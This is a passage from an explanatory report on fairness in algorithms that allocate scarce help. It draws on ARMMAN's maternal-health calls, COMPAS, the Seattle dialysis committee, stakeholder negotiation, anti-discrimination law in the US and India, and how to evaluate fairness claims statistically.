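An organisation could add a guaranteed minimum chance for everyone to any of the more expressive methods by setting aside part of the budget. With 71 calls a week for 2,127 women, ARMMAN could give every woman at least a 1 per cent chance of a call each week by setting aside about 21 calls. A learned reward or a written command could be used to allocate the other 50, and a mistake in it could not reduce anyone's chance to zero. But about 15 of the 21 calls would go to low-risk women, whom the charity had wanted to call less often.

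## When the two conflict, which should give way?

The charity ARMMAN wanted women without schooling to receive a larger share of health workers' calls than their share of enrolments. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee choosing patients for dialysis gave heavy weight to their economic status. Both approaches would be unfair under a criterion that requires equal rates for every group. Yet many people would think the charity was right and the committee was wrong, so neither stakeholders' views nor formal criteria can always come first.

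Some researchers respond that formal criteria mostly address the wrong question. Others value them as a check on biased people. Still others think the people involved have to negotiate what fairness means. In some cases, the law has already settled the matter.

### Is fairness a property of an algorithm?

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a "category error", because only a whole system of decisions can be fair or unfair. That system includes the institution, its staff, the people it makes decisions about and the society they live in.

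One of the essay's examples is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan asks whether the tool would have been just without that gap. Courts would still have used it to lock people up for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that defendants could hardly challenge.

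In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal led the government to resign in 2021. Narayanan counts this among the cases where the main fault was a lack of procedural protection, such as a chance to appeal. People would still have lacked that protection if the rate of false accusations had been the same in every group.

An algorithm's own statistics may reveal little about its effects. After judges in Kentucky began to use risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this gap. The scores were no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion, but judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban areas. Within the same county, release rates rose similarly for Black and white defendants.

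An algorithm can also pass a bias audit and be useless. A tool that scored people at random would satisfy most of the usual fairness criteria. Makers of hiring software often advertise bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no company that has let outsiders test whether its product works. One video tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after somebody digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

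Conservation has a similar problem. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed six researchers about why AI projects for social impact fail. One described a wildlife project that a government minister had welcomed. The rangers said they needed better shoes and guns to face well-armed poachers, and did not need AI. A fairer way to allocate patrols would not have met either need.

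Many researchers who work on fairness accept much of this argument. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of a textbook that Narayanan co-wrote, says that technical fixes are only a small fraction of the measures needed. In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli pair the essay with a chapter by Margaret Mitchell, who also thinks that fairness cannot be defined apart from a context. In a blog post, shirandudy agrees with the essay and asks who has to use automated services at all. A patient on public insurance may get a mental health chatbot while a richer one sees a therapist, and comparing only the chatbot's users would not reveal this difference.

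### What can an agency do next week?

A court could stop using risk scores and an employer could drop video tests, but a housing authority with 100 homes and 200 applicants still has to choose who gets a home, and it may have only a few days to decide.

Narayanan points out that no budget is truly fixed, because the money for data and models could pay for more help. ARMMAN's 2021 trial allows a rough test of this idea. Calls chosen by the algorithm prevented 622 drops in listening, while the same number of calls made in order of enrolment prevented 101. If the benefit grew in proportion to the number of calls, ARMMAN would have needed about 1,400 calls a week, instead of 225, to do as well without the algorithm. Even if the true advantage is smaller, the model would have had to be very expensive for extra calls to be better value.

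The balance may be different in Allegheny County, where a list based only on tenants' most recent use of homelessness services did three-quarters as well as the best models. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend that researchers always report how well a single variable performs. A partner organisation can then judge whether a complex model is worth maintaining. A simple rule is also easier to explain to people who are passed over, and easier for them to dispute.

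The essay also draws on Charles Lindblom, who observed in 1959 that administrators usually find out what they value by comparing particular policies and choosing between them, rather than by agreeing on their values first. An agency could do this within a week by drawing up two or three lists, each from a different rule, and asking staff and clients which they prefer.

But people who compare lists need to know who gains and who loses from each one. That requires counting how many people in each group would get help and estimating how they would fare, and formal criteria are made up of such figures. Narayanan accepts them as "diagnostics" that may point to a problem, but never as constraints that a system must satisfy. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, but the measurements are still needed to compare the lists.

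Discretion and appeals would correct some of the mistakes that figures miss, but discretion can also make decisions worse. In one study Narayanan cites, only 10 per cent of judges improved on the algorithm's predictions when they overrode them. Those judges seemed to have information that the algorithm lacked, so an agency would do well to find out which of its staff have such information before it gives all of them the same freedom.

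The essay is least helpful on how far to correct for past injustice. Narayanan wants democratic politics to settle that question, but admits that redistribution is unpopular with the American public. If the public does not want to help a group, it is unlikely to protect that group when homes are scarce.

### Criteria as a check on biased judgement

Seattle's dialysis centre could treat only a few of the people who would die without treatment. Doctors picked out the medically suitable patients, then a committee made up mostly of people without medical training, which became known as the "God committee", chose among them. Lee and colleagues trained an algorithm on judgements about food donations. An algorithm trained in the same way on the committee's choices would have learned to turn poorer patients away, which is why Das cites the case as a warning.

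A formal criterion would have let outsiders check the committee's decisions. Suppose that 100 suitable patients are well off, 100 are poor, and the committee gives 16 of its 20 places to the well-off. Outsiders can see that a well-off patient had four times a poor patient's chance of a place, without knowing what the members were thinking.

The check works only if somebody compares the right groups, and a committee that favours the well-off may not think to compare patients by wealth. Even with equal selection rates across income groups, the members could still have picked the most respectable patients within each group. A lottery among all 200 suitable patients would have prevented both kinds of favouritism by giving each patient a 10 per cent chance, but it would have ignored differences that might matter, such as how long each would live on dialysis.

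In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance scheme, to almost everyone with kidney failure, which made such committees unnecessary. This supports Narayanan, because no rule for sharing out 20 places could have helped as many people. But someone whose kidneys failed in 1962 could not wait ten years for a better policy, so a fairer rule would still have mattered a great deal in the meantime.

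Formal criteria can be biased too. Das warns that apparent objectivity can hide the biases of whoever designed a system, and cites an argument that some criteria harm the groups they are meant to protect. Criteria also conflict with each other. In the invented housing programme, the gaps in improvement and regret always add up to 10 points, so narrowing one widens the other.

The authority can, however, set a tolerance for each measure. If it allows a gap of up to 5 points on both, only the equal split of 50 homes to each group passes. If it allows 8 points, group A can receive anything from 46 to 54 homes. Two conflicting criteria can therefore still rule out extreme allocations and leave the organisation free to choose among the rest. But the authority has to choose the tolerance without a figure from theory.

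When an allocation falls outside the tolerance, the organisation could either change it or publish a reason that follows from the purpose of the help. Under this test, the criterion would give way in ARMMAN's case, because the charity believed that mothers at higher risk had more to gain from the calls. The Seattle committee would have had to change its allocation, because a poor patient needed dialysis as much as a rich one.

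Some cases will remain in dispute because both sides have serious arguments, as with the decision by Britain's transplant service to count only five years of extra life, which younger patients have reason to oppose. Narayanan adds that the move to algorithms in transplants has favoured the greatest total benefit over other values, with little public awareness or debate.

### Fairness as something to negotiate

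If both sides have good reasons, one answer is for them to negotiate. Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025), in *Negotiating AI fairness*, argue that no objective definition of fairness exists, so the people involved have to compromise. They add that negotiations usually favour whoever has more power, and that fairer systems require a change in who holds power.

Their evidence comes from a European research project about loans, identity checks and academic citations. They interviewed 29 experts, mostly from the social sciences and computer science, and collected 171 complete survey responses. A total of 59 people took part in their six workshops for groups such as migrants, unemployed people and women at risk of social exclusion. The researchers do not claim that the results are representative, and say that their own concern about inequality guided their methods.

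Experts and lay participants each noticed things the other group missed. One expert had found that lenders wanted AI to be systematic, while their clients wanted it to be compassionate and to consider their history. Only the lay participants asked for flexibility, but they overlooked robustness, meaning whether a system still works in conditions its designers did not expect. A migrant in one workshop expected a lower rating because of migration status alone, while another participant felt comfortable as "an educated white young male".

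The project also tried to turn people's opinions into a formal criterion. Computer scientists picked measures that could apply and broke them into simple parts. Social scientists helped put the parts into ordinary language, and 48 stakeholders then ranked four things that a system could equalise between groups.

| What to equalise | Loans | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people approved | Less important | Less important |
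| Share of those who should be approved who are approved | Clear favourite | Among the top three |
| Share of those who should be rejected who are rejected | Less important | Among the top three |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | Less important | Among the top three |

Equal approval rates are the most studied criterion in the field, so their low position is a useful warning to researchers. But that position, like the credit ratings in Luo and colleagues' study, provides little evidence about scarce help.

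The exercise was also closer to a survey than to a negotiation. The stakeholders ranked options that experts had prepared, and the researchers compared the average ranks. Nobody had to compromise or persuade anyone else. The options did not include having no system.

### When talks fail, or some people are absent

Gibin and colleagues suggest that unresolved conflicts can prompt useful reflection. A housing authority has less time for this, because a home may stand empty while the two sides talk. The authority needs a rule for what happens if the talks fail, and that rule affects the outcome even when they succeed.

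Suppose a charity and a residents' group negotiate over who should receive 100 calls. If they fail to agree, the charity can still make 40 calls to people it chooses, and the residents get no say. An agreement makes all 100 calls possible, a gain of 60. If the two sides split that gain equally, the charity chooses who gets 70 of the calls and the residents choose who gets 30. The charity gets the larger share, despite the two sides having equal votes, because it could make 40 calls without an agreement. The sides could remove this advantage by agreeing beforehand that, if talks fail, a lottery will decide who gets all 100 calls.

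Researchers also influence the balance of power by choosing whom to talk to. Some of the researchers Majumdar and colleagues interviewed looked for a "champion" inside the partner organisation, and one found it easiest to work with people trained in economics, game theory or probability. Such a champion probably helps a project survive but may already think about fairness as the researchers do, and a ranger who wants better shoes may have no one to speak for them.

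Negotiation is weakest when the people with most at stake are absent. Kiva's future borrowers cannot attend a workshop, and people who avoid homelessness services seldom do. Those who attend can reach an agreement that disadvantages those who are absent. A minimum-chance guarantee protects people whom nobody has thought to represent. An organisation could reasonably let participants negotiate everything above that minimum, but not the minimum itself.

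### Where the law decides

Even if officials in Los Angeles think the proposed policies are fair, the law limits their freedom to adopt them, because the policies treat applicants differently by race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in programmes that receive federal money. The Fair Housing Act forbids housing discrimination on those grounds, and also on the basis of religion, sex, disability or having children in the household.

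In a 2023 case about admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, the Supreme Court restated that a public body may classify people by race only if it has a compelling reason and uses race no more than that reason requires. Apart from university admissions, the Court's earlier decisions had accepted only two such reasons: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons. A general pattern of disadvantage is not enough, so the Los Angeles policies would probably fail in court. Federal courts are somewhat less strict about sex, and they seldom object when a service favours people with low incomes.

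Neither statute forbids an authority from recording race and comparing results. Los Angeles can therefore still check for parity and respond without sorting applicants by race, for example by using a less biased questionnaire or giving people better support after they move in. Narayanan recalls a warning that the researcher Solon Barocas gave in 2017. Much of the work on fair algorithms, Barocas thought, could turn out to be a hidden form of affirmative action, and people would oppose it once they noticed.

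India's Constitution permits much more. Article 15 forbids the state to discriminate against citizens solely on grounds such as religion, caste or sex. But it also allows special provision for women and children, for "socially and educationally backward classes", and for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which are officially listed communities that have long faced exclusion. A 2019 amendment allowed similar provision for economically weaker people outside those groups.

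A government programme such as Kilkari could therefore give priority to women from Scheduled Castes, within limits the courts have set, if it had the data to identify them. Article 15 does not require it to do so. ARMMAN's preference in mMitra was based on income and education, which are not among the grounds the article forbids, and the article's main rule applies to the state rather than to private charities.

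The two countries therefore have opposite rules on whether an algorithm may use group membership to help a disadvantaged group, which researchers often treat as a purely technical question. But neither country's law specifies whether to use maximin or seek the highest total, or how much priority a poorer woman should have. Organisations still have to decide most of what this report has described, and they need evidence about the results.

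### What it takes to show that a system is fair

Majumdar and colleagues cite a finding that 72 per cent of AI projects for social impact never leave research and development. Wilder and Zhou, who work in this field, think its standards are too low even for systems that do reach the public. Reviewers reward researchers for deploying a new method, and do not always ask for good evidence that it helped anyone.

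Wilder and Zhou's first concern is what researchers measure. Health projects often count how many people engage with messages because digital platforms already record it, and Wilder and Zhou want researchers to show how such figures relate to people's welfare. The same applies to measures of fairness. A system could get two groups of mothers to listen equally often and still leave their health unequal, if one group could do much less with the advice for lack of money or transport.

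A trial that is large enough to measure an average effect may also be far too small to compare groups. If 2.8 per cent of the women in ARMMAN's 2021 trial had no formal education, as in the later audit, each of its three groups contained about 215 of them. Uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of people:

√(7,668 / 215) ≈ 6.

An estimate of how the calls affected these women would have been about six times as uncertain as the estimate for everyone, which was only just statistically significant. A finding of "no significant difference" between groups would therefore have meant very little. Small studies can easily produce that finding even when the groups do differ, so anyone claiming fairness should also state how large a difference the study could have missed.

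Allocation systems are also difficult to evaluate because calling one woman means not calling another. Ideally, researchers would randomise whole populations, using an algorithm to allocate help in some and another method in the rest, but a charity with a single programme can hardly do this. Wilder and Zhou point to newer methods that use data from one population to estimate how much the help benefits the people an algorithm selects. Those methods can show that the algorithm selects people who benefit, but judging fairness also requires knowing what happened to the people it passed over.

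Comparisons before and after a launch are easy to misread. Suppose the gap between two groups was 16, 14 and 12 points in the three years before a new system launched, and 11 points in its first year. The average before the launch was 14, so the system seems to have narrowed the gap by 3 points. But the gap was already shrinking by 2 points a year and would have reached 10 if that trend had continued, so the system may have left it 1 point wider than it would otherwise have been. Wilder and Zhou ask researchers to report such trends, and any change in who uses the service. They think a small pilot can show that a system is workable and reveal practical problems, but usually cannot support claims about its effects.

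They also want researchers to register their plans publicly before a trial begins. This matters even more for fairness than for average effects, because a team that compares five characteristics on four measures makes 20 comparisons. If the system treats every group alike and the comparisons are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the usual threshold. Conversely, a team that wants good news may be tempted to report only a criterion that its system meets, and because the criteria conflict, it can often find one.

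A registered plan would name the groups, the criterion and the largest acceptable gap, so the partner organisation and the researchers would have to settle their disagreement about fairness before either knew which groups the system would favour.
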